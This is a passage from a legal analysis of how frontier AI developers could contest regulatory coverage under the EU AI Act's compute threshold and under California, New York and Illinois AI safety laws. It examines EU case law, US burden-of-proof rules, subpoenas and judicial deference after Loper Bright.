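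The laboratory must notify the Commission before the model exists, when it can only forecast the model's scores. ByteDance was able to send a further letter a month after its notification and then meet Commission officials. The laboratory would be wise to file its forecasts immediately and send actual scores as soon as it has them, since evidence that arrives after the Commission's decision may be useless in court.

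### Zalando, Amazon and the supervisory fees

The Digital Services Act covers a platform with 45 million monthly users and has no rebuttable presumption. The operation count similarly decides coverage in the American states. Disputes under the Act have therefore been about how to count users and whether the threshold is lawful.

Zalando, a fashion retailer, sells clothes itself and lets other companies sell on its website. It is a platform only for the outside sellers' business. The Commission counted all of its users, about 83 million a month. Zalando put the relevant number at about 31 million, based on the outside sellers' share of sales. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the General Court upheld the designation. Zalando could not tell which of the 83 million users had seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission was entitled to assume that all of them had.

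An AI provider could face the same reasoning if its records did not separate training from other work. Suppose a company's chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the company claimed that 3 × 10^24 went to research that does not count. If it could not identify those operations, the Commission might count all 1.2 × 10^25. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Act does not define training compute in the way the Digital Services Act defines users, but in both cases only the company could have kept the necessary records.

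In *Amazon EU v Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged the threshold itself, not the count of its users. It argued that online shops do not pose systemic risks and that the duties violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. It had to show that the legislators had exceeded their wide discretion, and the General Court found that they had not. A provider that argued the 10^25 threshold was outdated would face the same difficulty, but unlike Amazon, it could cite the Commission's duty to keep the threshold up to date.

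Meta and TikTok had more success challenging the fees that large platforms pay for their own supervision. The fee depends partly on a platform's number of users and is capped at 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide annual net income. The Commission had set out its method of estimating user numbers in the decisions that fixed each company's fee. The companies argued that the Digital Services Act required the Commission to lay down the method in a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. In September 2025 the General Court agreed and annulled the decisions, without requiring the companies to prove that their user numbers were wrong. It left the decisions' effects in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

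A provider could try the same argument against the Commission's rules for counting training compute, which appear only in the guidelines. Article 53 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how providers measure the computing they document. If the Commission designated a model because the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data pushed the count above 10^25, the provider could object that the Commission had imposed a counting rule without using the proper procedure. The Commission would answer that its guidelines are not binding and only explain what the words "computation used for its training" already mean. This answer would probably suffice if the Commission defends its reading from the Act itself and does not treat the guidelines as law.

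### How far the AI Act's wording differs

The parts of the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act that let a company contest its status share several phrases, but they differ in ways that could change the result:

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must present | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception | The same |
| When the Commission may reject them | If they do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question | If they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider could not demonstrate the absence of systemic risk |
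| What happens if the arguments are strong but not conclusive | The Commission may open a market investigation | No separate procedure |
| Deadline for the Commission's decision | 45 working days from complete information | None |

The General Court based its high standard of proof on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the statute it was interpreting. Article 52 contains only "exceptionally", but the Commission states in its guidelines that it will ask whether a provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider could argue that the legislators left that word out deliberately and meant the test to be easier.

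The Commission could reply that Article 52 of the AI Act is harder to satisfy in another way, because the provider must "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* explains that under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can accept a company's arguments outright, as it did with Samsung's, or open an investigation if they call the presumption into question. The AI Act provides for no such investigation. ByteDance argued on appeal that calling its status into question was enough, and that argument would therefore be difficult to use under Article 52.

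Article 52 is unclear about what happens when good evidence points both ways. Suppose a laboratory submits thorough test results, and half of the experts conclude that its model is among the most advanced while the other half disagree. The laboratory has substantiated its arguments but has not demonstrated that they are right. Article 52 requires the Commission to reject the arguments only when the provider has done neither, so the laboratory could say that the Commission has no duty to reject them. The Commission would say that the party with the burden of persuasion loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Commission's reading fits the idea of a presumption better, but the wording also allows the laboratory's.

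The definition of high-impact capabilities helps providers near the threshold. An AI model meets it only by matching or exceeding the most advanced models, so evidence that a model is far behind them bears directly on whether it qualifies. A platform, by contrast, can be an important gateway even if a competitor is much larger, and several can be gateways at once. The Commission might object that exceptions must be exceptional and that too many providers of models above 10^25 could claim to be far behind. If that many could, the threshold is probably too low, and the Commission could raise it.

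The lack of a deadline in Article 52 may also weaken the rule against new evidence. The General Court said it was strict partly because the Commission must designate gatekeepers quickly, and it distinguished competition cases, in which companies had relied on evidence first produced in court. A provider could fairly object to losing the right to present new evidence for the sake of a speed that the Act does not require.

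### How closely the courts check the Commission's judgement

EU judges interpret statutes for themselves, so they would decide afresh whether synthetic data counts as training. They also check whether the Commission has its facts right. Whether a training run took 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations is mostly a question of fact. For complex technical or economic assessments, such as whether a model ranks among the most advanced, they normally ask only whether the Commission made a "manifest error", one serious enough to make its conclusion implausible.

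The Court of Justice set out the limits of this restraint in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission had blocked a packaging company's takeover of a maker of bottling machinery, largely because of predictions about how the merged company would behave. The court ruled against the Commission and held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions.

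Suppose the Commission designated a model because it scored highly on three benchmarks, although the provider had submitted poor results on five others. A court could ask whether the three scores were correct, whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, and why the Commission disregarded the other five results, but it would not rank the models itself. If the Commission had good answers, the designation would stand even if the judges suspected that another expert would have concluded differently. Article 52 does not specify how sure the Commission must be before it designates a model. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), another merger case, the Court of Justice held that "more likely than not" was enough, and it may well apply the same standard here.

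Judges also make up for their restraint by being stricter about procedure. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty, and the Commission refused because it thought a European one was just as good. The Court of Justice found the decision invalid because the experts the Commission had consulted lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had not been able to put its case to them, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons. A provider could raise similar objections if the Commission relied on evaluators who did not understand the provider's type of model.

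The AI Act's detailed rules on hearing a provider before a fine do not extend to designation, but the provider still has a right to be heard. In *ByteDance*, the General Court held that this right applied under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, even though the Digital Markets Act's list of decisions that require a hearing also left out ByteDance's designation. To have a designation annulled for lack of a hearing, a provider need not prove that a hearing would have changed the decision, only that the possibility cannot be ruled out entirely.

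### Bringing an annulment action

A provider can only ask a court to annul a decision, and under Article 52 there may be no decision to annul. If the provider's model crosses the threshold and the provider notifies the Commission without asking for an exception, the model falls into the category automatically. Courts also generally refuse to hear challenges to non-binding guidelines. To get before a judge, the provider would have to request an exception and be refused, or wait for the Commission to designate its model or impose a fine.

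It would then bring its case in the General Court within the usual two months and ten days. ByteDance filed on 16 November 2023, ten weeks after its designation. According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, it also asked the court to suspend its duties, arguing that they would cause serious and irreparable harm, and the court refused in February 2024. The judges agreed to an expedited procedure because the case raised new questions of general interest, and they gave judgment eight months after ByteDance filed. Zalando and Amazon each waited more than two years for judgment.

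Bringing a case does not suspend the provider's duties, and few companies persuade a court to suspend them. Amazon briefly succeeded in September 2023, when the General Court's president suspended its duty to publish a database of the advertisements it showed. The Court of Justice reversed that order six months later. An AI provider would find it hard to argue that paying for safety tests caused irreparable harm, because courts rarely treat financial loss as irreparable. It might have a stronger argument if a duty would force it to reveal trade secrets.

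If the provider wins, the effect depends on which decision the court annuls. If it annuls an Annex XIII designation, a model that does not meet the condition in Article 51 falls outside the category, though the Commission could designate it again with better reasons. Annulling a refusal to grant an exception would help the provider much less. The model would still be above the threshold and the presumption would still apply, so the provider would have to keep complying while the Commission reconsidered its arguments. EU judges can replace the Commission's decision with their own only in a case about a fine, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

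Either side may appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. In October 2026, three years after its designation, ByteDance was still waiting for a ruling on its appeal. An AI provider would probably have replaced the disputed model by then, but the ruling would still matter for its newer models.

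## Who must prove coverage in American courts

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that wants an exception has to prove that it qualifies. American courts usually start from the opposite position, because whoever asks a court for a remedy must prove the facts that justify it. If California's attorney general sues a company for not publishing a safety framework, the state must prove that the company is covered, but the company must prove any exemption it relies on. The burden of proof also changes if the dispute arises during an investigation or after an agency has ruled.

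### The party that asks for relief

Brian Schaffer was a Maryland student with learning disabilities whose parents thought the school district's plan for him was inadequate. The judge at their hearing found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same hearing judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because the education statute did not allocate it and the parents were seeking relief.

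In *Schaffer*, the parents' best argument was that the school district knew far more than they did. Courts sometimes relieve a party of proving facts that only its opponent knows, but the majority noted that this rule has many qualifications. The parents could inspect the school's records and get an independent evaluation of their son, so they had a realistic chance of proving their case. An AI developer also knows far more than the state, but if the attorney general can demand its records, a court that followed *Schaffer* would have little reason to shift the burden on that ground alone.

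*Schaffer* concerned a federal statute, and California has its own rule. Under the California Legislature's *Section 500* (2024), each party must prove every fact essential to the claim or defence it asserts. *Evidence Code section 115* sets the usual standard of proof at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Under *Burden Of Proof On Specific Issues* (2009), an older edition of the same code, whoever accuses a person of wrongdoing must prove it. Courts can depart from the general rule if a statute, a constitution or an earlier decision allocates the burden differently, according to *Burdens*, a chapter on California evidence law.

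A person's legal status can be one of these essential facts. In *Fillmore v. Irvine* (1983), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, a worker could sue only if he was a licensed contractor or an employee. He claimed to be an employee, and the court observed that section 500 would ordinarily require him to prove it. Being a large frontier developer is a similar status, and the state's claim for a penalty depends on it.

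In the fictional suit over a missing framework, the attorney general would have to prove that:

- the model is a foundation model;
- its training took more than 10^26 operations;
- the defendant trained it, and itself used that much computing power;
- the defendant and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year;
- the defendant did not publish a compliant framework.

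The company wins if the state fails on any one of these points, although it may not bother to dispute the easy ones.

SB 53 contains one special rule about proof, which applies to whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Because the California Legislature expressly put the burden on developers there but not for coverage, a court would probably infer that it meant to keep the ordinary rule for coverage.

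New York and Illinois also appear to have left the ordinary burden of proof in place. National Law Review's summary of the Illinois act mentions no special rule about proof. It describes enforcement by the attorney general alone, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028, so a suit there in 2027 would have to concern something else, such as a missing disclosure statement. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, with full reports going to the attorney general. These would do little to help prove coverage, because a company that thinks it is not covered would not commission one.

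### The first ruling might come from an employee's suit

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the whistleblower rules let employees sue, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. These rules protect staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. Suppose a company fires a safety engineer who warned the attorney general about a model. If the company argues that it is not a frontier developer, the court must decide whether SB 53 covers the company before it reaches the special rule about proof.

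The engineer would have to prove the operation count but not the company's revenue, because the ban on retaliation applies to frontier developers of any size. She might already know a good deal about the training run, and she could demand the company's records once she had sued.

She could also ask the court for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, before trial. Under SB 53, the court must grant appropriate relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe a violation occurred. This standard is easier to meet than the one at trial, so an outside estimate of training compute might be enough. A judge could therefore treat a company as covered for several months and later rule that it never was.

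If the engineer lost on coverage, she might still win under Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. That law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law, whether or not their employer is a frontier developer. A lawyer would probably plead both claims, and a judge who could decide the case under the general law might never rule on coverage.

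### When the company relies on an exemption

The main exception to the default rule is that a party claiming an exemption usually has to prove it. In *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948), Morton gave its largest discount to buyers of at least 50,000 cases of salt a year, and only five companies had ever bought enough to get it. Federal law restricted such price differences but allowed those that reflected actual cost savings. The Supreme Court held that Morton had to prove the savings. The statute's wording supported this, but the Court also relied on the general rule that whoever claims a special exception must show that it applies.

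In *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953), the Supreme Court applied the same approach to an animal-feed company that sold unregistered shares to its staff. The company relied on an exemption for sales that did not involve a "public offering" and said it had offered the shares only to "key employees", who included a stenographer and a bakeshop foreman. The Court thought it fair to make the company prove the exemption, and the company had not shown that such employees had the kind of information that registration would have given them.

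*NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001) is more useful for AI statutes, because the exclusion in that case was part of a definition. American labour law protects "employees" and defines the term to exclude supervisors. A care home argued that six of its nurses were supervisors. The Supreme Court agreed with the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the law, that the employer had to prove this, partly because it is easier to show that a nurse has one of the twelve supervisory powers listed in the statute than to show that she has none. The care home still won, because the Board had misread what the statute counts as supervision.

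A company that must prove an exemption normally has to show only that the exemption more likely than not applies. In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor argued that it owed its sales representatives no overtime because they were exempt as outside salesmen. The lower courts required clear and convincing evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard because Congress had not called for it. The Court recognised exceptions where a statute or the Constitution requires a higher standard, or where the government takes unusually severe action against a person, such as removing citizenship.

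A company facing a penalty is unlikely to persuade a court that the state should have to meet a stricter standard too. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument about proof of fraud from a mutual fund manager whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred from advising investors. *E.M.D. Sales* and *Steadman* interpret federal statutes, but California's section 115 sets the same default.

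### Is the revenue condition an exemption?

The attorney general could describe the $500 million condition as an exemption for small companies, which is a fair account of its purpose. The company also knows its own revenue, and knows better than the state which other companies it controls. On this view, a frontier developer would have to prove that it was small enough to be exempt.

The wording supports the company. The revenue condition is part of the definition of a large frontier developer, and the penalties section begins with "a large frontier developer that fails" to do certain things. It does not impose penalties on every frontier developer and then excuse the small ones. A legislative analysis (California Legislature, 2025) likewise describes the bill's main duties as falling on developers that use a specified amount of computing and have revenue above $500 million.

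The same statute contains a real exception to its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban "does not apply" to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The California Assembly described that change as "exempting" such statements. A company relying on the exception would probably have to prove that its statement met both conditions.

A close federal precedent is *Arbaugh v. Y & H Corp.* (2006). The main federal law against job discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 employees. A New Orleans waitress won $40,000 from a restaurant for sexual harassment. Two weeks after the judgment, the restaurant argued for the first time that it had too few employees to be covered. The Supreme Court held that the number of employees was an element of her claim, and that the restaurant had raised the point too late.

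*Arbaugh* supports treating the revenue condition as something the state must prove. It also means that a developer that says nothing about coverage until after it has lost may not be able to raise the issue. California courts have their own rules on late arguments, but a developer would be unwise to rely on them.

Other provisions are easier to classify, though the wording does not settle every case:

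| Provision | How the statute puts it | Who probably has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training took more than 10^26 operations | Part of the definition of a frontier model | The state |
| Revenue was above $500 million | Part of the definition of a large frontier developer | The state |
| The model has a link to New York | Limits the models to which New York's act applies | The state, though less clearly |
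| Outsiders got the model mainly to develop or evaluate it | California's definition of "deploy" "does not include" this | The company, though less clearly |
| A misleading statement was reasonable and made in good faith | California's ban "does not apply" | The company |
| An accredited New York university did the work as academic research | New York's act exempts it | The university |
| A duty strictly conflicts with a federal contract | California's act "shall not apply" to that extent | The company |

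The row about evaluation resembles *Kentucky River*. A company might give a new model to 3,000 outside programmers, call them testers, and publish no transparency report. The attorney general would first show that outsiders had the model. The company would then be the natural party to explain that evaluation was the main purpose, since it chose the testers and knows what it asked them to do.

State law has no such exclusions for the operation count. If the company says that 2 × 10^25 of the operations were failed experiments, it is denying part of the state's case, not claiming an exemption. The state must still prove that the operations that count exceed 10^26. If a legislature defined training compute as all computing used in a project "except" research, a company would probably have to prove which operations were research.

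### Before anyone sues

An agency can usually investigate a company before proving that the statute applies to it. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), the Secretary of Labor was checking whether a shoe manufacturer with government contracts had paid the wages that federal law required. She subpoenaed payroll records from several plants, but the company said the law did not cover those plants. A trial judge wanted to decide coverage first. The Supreme Court held that he should have enforced the subpoena and let the Secretary consider coverage herself.

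In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspapers refused to hand over records that would show whether federal wage law applied to them. The Court again enforced the subpoenas. If an agency had to prove coverage before it could see the records, it often could not do so, because the evidence it needed would be in those records.

California follows a similar rule. Its Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue subpoenas during an investigation. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the state's supreme court held that the agency must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A demand for the training logs of one model near the threshold should pass this test, but a demand for every email the company's engineers ever sent would probably fail.

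The company can at first refuse to obey the subpoena and make the attorney general ask a judge to enforce it. It can also ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential. But claiming that it is not a frontier developer would be a weak reason to refuse, since the attorney general is trying to find out whether it is one.

The attorney general has to prove coverage at trial but can get most of the evidence before deciding whether to sue, so the default rule is less harsh on the state than it first appears. For the same reason, a company just under the threshold should keep its logs even if it has no duty to publish anything.

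### A developer that sues first

A company that does not want to wait for a penalty suit could ask a court to declare that its model is not covered. The company would then be the plaintiff, so the default rule seems to give it the burden of proof. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning for patents in *Medtronic v. Mirowski Family Ventures* (2014). Medtronic, which made heart devices under a patent licence, sued for a declaration that certain products did not infringe the licensed patents. The Court held that the patent owner still had to prove infringement, just as if it had sued first.

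One of the Court's reasons applies well to AI models. Suppose the evidence about an operation count is evenly balanced. If the developer sued for a declaration and bore the burden, it would lose. If the attorney general then sued for a penalty and bore the burden, the state would lose too, and two lawsuits would have left open whether the developer had to comply.

However, the developer could not get this ruling against California in a federal court. *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984) bars federal courts from ordering state officials to obey state law, and SB 53 is a state law. The developer would have to sue in a California court, which is not bound by *Medtronic* because that case interpreted a federal statute. Section 500 puts the burden of proof on the party asserting the claim for relief, and the attorney general could argue that the developer is now that party.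 The developer could answer that it is only denying in advance a claim the state would bring. The developer's argument is stronger, but a cautious lawyer would prepare to carry the burden.

A California court will also require an actual controversy before it issues a declaratory judgment. It may tell a company to wait if the company is only unsure whether its next training run will cross the threshold. A letter from the attorney general threatening a penalty would make the suit much easier to bring.

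### If an agency decides first

No American state has a procedure for designating frontier models, but New York's daily penalty for certain failures to file requires notice and a hearing. Under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, the party that starts the proceeding has the burden of proof unless another statute provides otherwise. New York officials would therefore have to prove that a company should have registered.

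The federal rule is similar. The Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof in formal hearings on "the proponent of a rule or order". For years the Department of Labor nevertheless ruled for claimants seeking compensation for work-related illness or injury when the evidence was evenly balanced. A hearing judge awarded benefits on this basis to Andrew Ondecko, who had worked as a coal miner for 31 years. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the practice in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The majority held that "burden of proof" in the act means the burden of persuasion, so a claimant loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

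This could matter if Congress set up a federal system. Members of Congress introduced two bills in July 2026, according to National Law Review. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties that depend on a developer's size, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. If either bill led to formal hearings on coverage, the agency could not adopt a policy of treating doubtful models as covered unless Congress authorised it by statute.

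But many agency decisions involve no formal hearing. *Steadman* explains that these provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act apply when a statute requires an agency to decide "on the record" after a hearing. A new statute might instead let officials designate a company after exchanging documents and letters with it.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let a council of financial regulators place a company under stricter supervision if its financial distress might threaten the whole economy. The council designated MetLife, a large insurer, in December 2014. MetLife sued under a provision that let a court decide only whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable or badly explained. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), a federal judge cancelled the designation because the council had said it would consider how likely a company was to get into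 distress, then didn't do so and didn't explain the change. The council had also ignored what designation would cost MetLife.

MetLife had to show a serious flaw in how the council reached its decision, not prove that its own collapse would be harmless. It found such a flaw by comparing the decision with the council's own guidance. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. A developer designated under a similar statute would do well to compare the agency's decision with everything the agency had previously published about its method.

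Evenly balanced evidence would help such a developer less in court than before the agency. If an official at a formal hearing finds the two sides equally convincing, the developer should win. But if the official finds the agency's expert slightly more convincing, a court will not reweigh the testimony. Under *Steadman*, the court checks whether the record contains evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, so the developer could lose even if the judge would have preferred its expert. How courts treat an agency's reading of the law is a separate matter.

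The developer also needs a decision that it can challenge. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company wanted to mine peat from a wetland in Minnesota. The Corps formally determined that the land contained waters protected by the Clean Water Act, so the company would need a costly permit. The government argued that before going to court, the company had to either apply for the permit or start mining and risk a penalty. The Supreme Court allowed the company to sue without doing either, because the Corps had finished considering the question and its answer had legal consequences. A decision in the company's favour would have protected it from government enforcement for five years.

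A formal ruling that a named model is covered would very likely meet this test if it triggered duties. An official's email saying that a model "seems to be over the line" would not, because the official might reconsider and the email would bind no one. A public list that an agency describes as informational is a harder case. A developer on the list would point to lost customers, but commercial harm is not a legal consequence. The developer would have a stronger argument if it could find a rule that treats listed and unlisted companies differently.

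### The borderline run in a California court

The company in the earlier example trained a model on 100,000 chips for 30 days. The run crossed California's threshold if average utilisation was above 39 per cent. The company has $2 billion in revenue and has released the model without publishing a framework, because it believes utilisation was lower.

The attorney general begins with an outside estimate. Journalists have reported the number of chips and the dates of the training run, and an analyst has assumed 40 per cent utilisation, which puts the total just over 10^26 operations. This estimate would justify an investigation but would be a poor basis for a trial, because the utilisation rate the analyst assumed is the fact in dispute.

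The state subpoenas the utilisation logs, the cloud provider's invoices, token counts and any internal compute estimates. *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, advises developers to catalogue their foundation models and estimate the total computing for each. An estimate made before the dispute is more believable than one made after the subpoena arrives. If the company's lawyers prepared the estimate, they may be able to keep their advice confidential, but not the logs they relied on.

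The company produces logs for the first 18 days, which show average utilisation of 41 per cent. It deleted the rest under a routine policy before it heard from the state. The run crossed the threshold if utilisation over the missing 12 days averaged more than 36 per cent.

When California's attorney general sues, the company normally has to verify its answer, so someone there must sign a denial under penalty of perjury. The judge can settle some disputes before any engineers testify. For example, if the company repeated calculations to save memory, whether the repeats count toward the statute's computing threshold is a question of law, and the ruling might decide the case.

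At the start, the state also has the burden of production. Under the California Legislature's *Burden Of Producing Evidence* (2010), an older edition of the code, that burden is on whichever party would lose on a fact if nobody produced any more evidence. The 18 days of logs and the invoices showing that the chips kept running should be enough to meet it. If the state's evidence were so strong that the judge would have to accept it, the company would have to produce contrary evidence or lose.

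The state might also rely on *Wolf v. Superior Court* (2003), in which the novelist whose book became *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* claimed that Disney had underpaid him. Alexi quotes a later California decision that cites *Wolf* for the rule that a defendant must come forward with evidence if it alone knows an essential fact. That rule would require the company to produce the evidence it has, which it has already done. *Wolf* also supported shifting the burden of persuasion where a defendant controlled financial records that it had to keep. This helps the state less, because SB 53 contains no general duty to keep training logs. It requires a developer to keep information for five years only if the developer removed it from a published document.

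Deleting the logs could still hurt the company. California's Evidence Code lets a judge or jury distrust weak evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence, and draw conclusions from deliberate suppression. If the company deleted the logs after it expected a lawsuit, the judge could impose penalties, possibly including an order treating the disputed fact as established. Routine deletion before anyone had raised the issue is much easier to defend, so the state would want to know whether the company kept the logs of its other training runs.

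Each side then calls an expert on utilisation. The state's expert says the missing 12 days were probably like the first 18, and puts their average at 40 per cent. She cites the cloud provider's power records, which show no large drop. The company's expert says a faulty network switch left many chips waiting for data and reduced the average to 32 per cent. He explains that waiting chips still use a good deal of power. The state's total is 1.04 × 10^26 and the company's is 9.6 × 10^25.

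California judges can exclude an expert whose opinion is speculation. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants sought hundreds of millions of dollars in lost profits. Its expert assumed that it would have grown to resemble the largest companies in the industry. The state's supreme court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony because he had no sound basis for the comparison. An expert who took 40 per cent from the usual range for large runs could face the same objection. The state's expert is less open to that objection because she relies on the logs and power records of this run. The company's expert should have repair records for the switch.

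The state loses if the judge finds the two accounts equally convincing, but it has proved that the run crossed the threshold if the judge thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that it did. The company cannot then avoid liability by showing that it honestly believed it was under the threshold, because the good-faith exception in SB 53 covers statements, not a failure to publish. Its honesty could still reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

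If the company won in California, New York's attorney general, who was not a party, could still sue over the same model, perhaps after finding a former engineer who kept copies of the missing logs. The California judgment would mean that the state had failed to prove its case, not that the run was below 10^26. If the company lost, New York could argue that the company may not dispute the operation count again. California has allowed outsiders to use an earlier judgment this way since *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), provided that the issue is identical and the losing party had a fair chance to contest it. A company with a model near the threshold in all three states therefore has a strong reason to spend heavily on the first case, even if the penalty is small.

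## How much weight federal courts give an agency's reading

Suppose Congress passes a safety statute for frontier models and puts the Department of Commerce in charge of it. The statute uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and, like the state laws, leaves open whether the training total includes the operations an older model used to write some of the training data. Commerce issues a rule that counts them. A company whose total is 8 × 10^25 without those operations and 1.1 × 10^26 with them asks a federal court to strike down the rule.

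Before June 2024, Commerce would probably have won. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court first asked whether Congress had answered the exact question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even one the judges would not have chosen. *Chevron* concerned the term "stationary source" in an air-pollution statute, which could mean either a whole plant or each piece of equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency read it to mean a whole plant, so a company could install dirtier equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. Congress had not addressed the question, so the Court accepted the agency's reading.

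The U.S. Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by fishing companies to a regulation that made them pay for the observers they had to carry on some voyages. The Court took the case only to reconsider *Chevron*, and six justices voted to overrule it. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". In their view, every statute has a single best meaning, and if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible".

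The judge in the company's case would therefore decide for herself what "training" means and uphold the rule only if she agreed with its definition. Commerce could still win, but it would need the better argument, whereas under *Chevron* a reasonable one was enough.

*Loper Bright* did not reopen earlier cases in which courts had upheld agency actions under *Chevron*. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) says it is unsettled whether this protects rulings by appeals courts, such as the one on small electric motors, or only the Supreme Court's own. The article comes from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that supports *Loper Bright*. There would be no earlier *Chevron* rulings on a new frontier-model statute.

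### The agency's view of its own reach

An agency may not impose a statute's duties on a model that the statute does not cover, so a dispute over coverage is also a dispute over the agency's power. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Federal Communications Commission had given local governments 90 or 150 days to act on applications for wireless antennas. Local governments argued that the agency had no power to set such deadlines and that courts should not defer to an agency on the scope of its own power. The Supreme Court held that *Chevron* applied. Justice Scalia saw no workable line between an agency that exceeds its jurisdiction and one that misapplies its statute in another way.

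The ruling fitted what appeals courts were already doing. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Barnett and Walker (2017) examined decisions from 2003 to 2013 and found that appeals courts applied *Chevron* to 74.3 per cent of questions about an agency's regulatory jurisdiction. When they applied it, the agency won 70.5 per cent of the time.

Chief Justice Roberts dissented in *City of Arlington* and wrote the Court's opinion in *Loper Bright* eleven years later. In *Loper Bright*, he wrote that a question about the scope of an agency's own power is perhaps where deferring to the agency is "least appropriate". Courts no longer give any of the deference that *City of Arlington* allowed. Scalia's point that jurisdictional questions are not a separate category still makes sense, but its effect has changed because judges now decide both jurisdictional and other statutory questions for themselves.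 Commerce could help decide which models it regulates only if Congress had given it that choice.

### When Congress lets the agency choose

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a decision to the agency. *Loper Bright* gives examples. Congress exempted some home companions for elderly people from wage rules and left the exemption's terms to be "defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary" of Labor. It also let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define a "substantial safety hazard". Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or give it leeway through flexible words such as "appropriate". In each case, the court decides how far the agency's discretion extends, then checks that the agency stayed within it and gave good reasons.

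For the federal statute on frontier models, a few words could make a large difference:

| What the statute provides | What Commerce may do | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the word "training" without a definition | Offer its reading | Is this the best reading? |
| "Training, as defined by regulations of the Secretary" | Choose a definition | Can the word bear this meaning, and did Commerce explain its choice? |
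| The threshold is an amount of training compute that the Secretary sets each year | Raise or lower the number | Did Commerce have good reasons for the number? |
| The Secretary may set "appropriate" technical conditions | Choose among several measures | Did Commerce stay within the statute's purpose and give good reasons? |

Under the second wording, Commerce could very probably count the older model's work. The company could still argue that Commerce had ignored a serious objection, such as that a developer who downloads synthetic data may not know how much computing went into it. But Commerce could not define "training" to include the computing that customers use after release, because the word does not cover that use.

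The statute in the small-motor case was less explicit. It required the Department of Energy to set testing requirements and efficiency standards for small electric motors, but it did not expressly tell the department to define them. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Department of Energy* (2011), the appeals court treated the ambiguity as enough reason to defer to the department's definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that the department could argue today that a power to set standards implies a power to decide which motors they cover, but that the argument would be less likely to succeed. If it failed, the court would compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose the one more faithful to the statute. Commerce would have the same problem if Congress told it to set reporting requirements for "frontier models" and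 left the definition vague.

The paper also describes a hypothetical federal version of the performance test in the SB 1047 draft. Suppose Commerce announced that by 2028 it took only 4 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 in 2024. Without express authority to set yearly figures, Commerce could face a challenge to the new number. It would have a stronger defense than the Energy Department, though, because the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of performance is largely a question of fact.

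### Persuasive weight under *Skidmore*

If Commerce has no delegated power to define training, it can still try to persuade the judge. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime for nights they spent on the premises waiting for fire alarms. The official in charge of federal wage law had published his views on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that such views do not bind judges but can guide them. How much weight the views get depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent.

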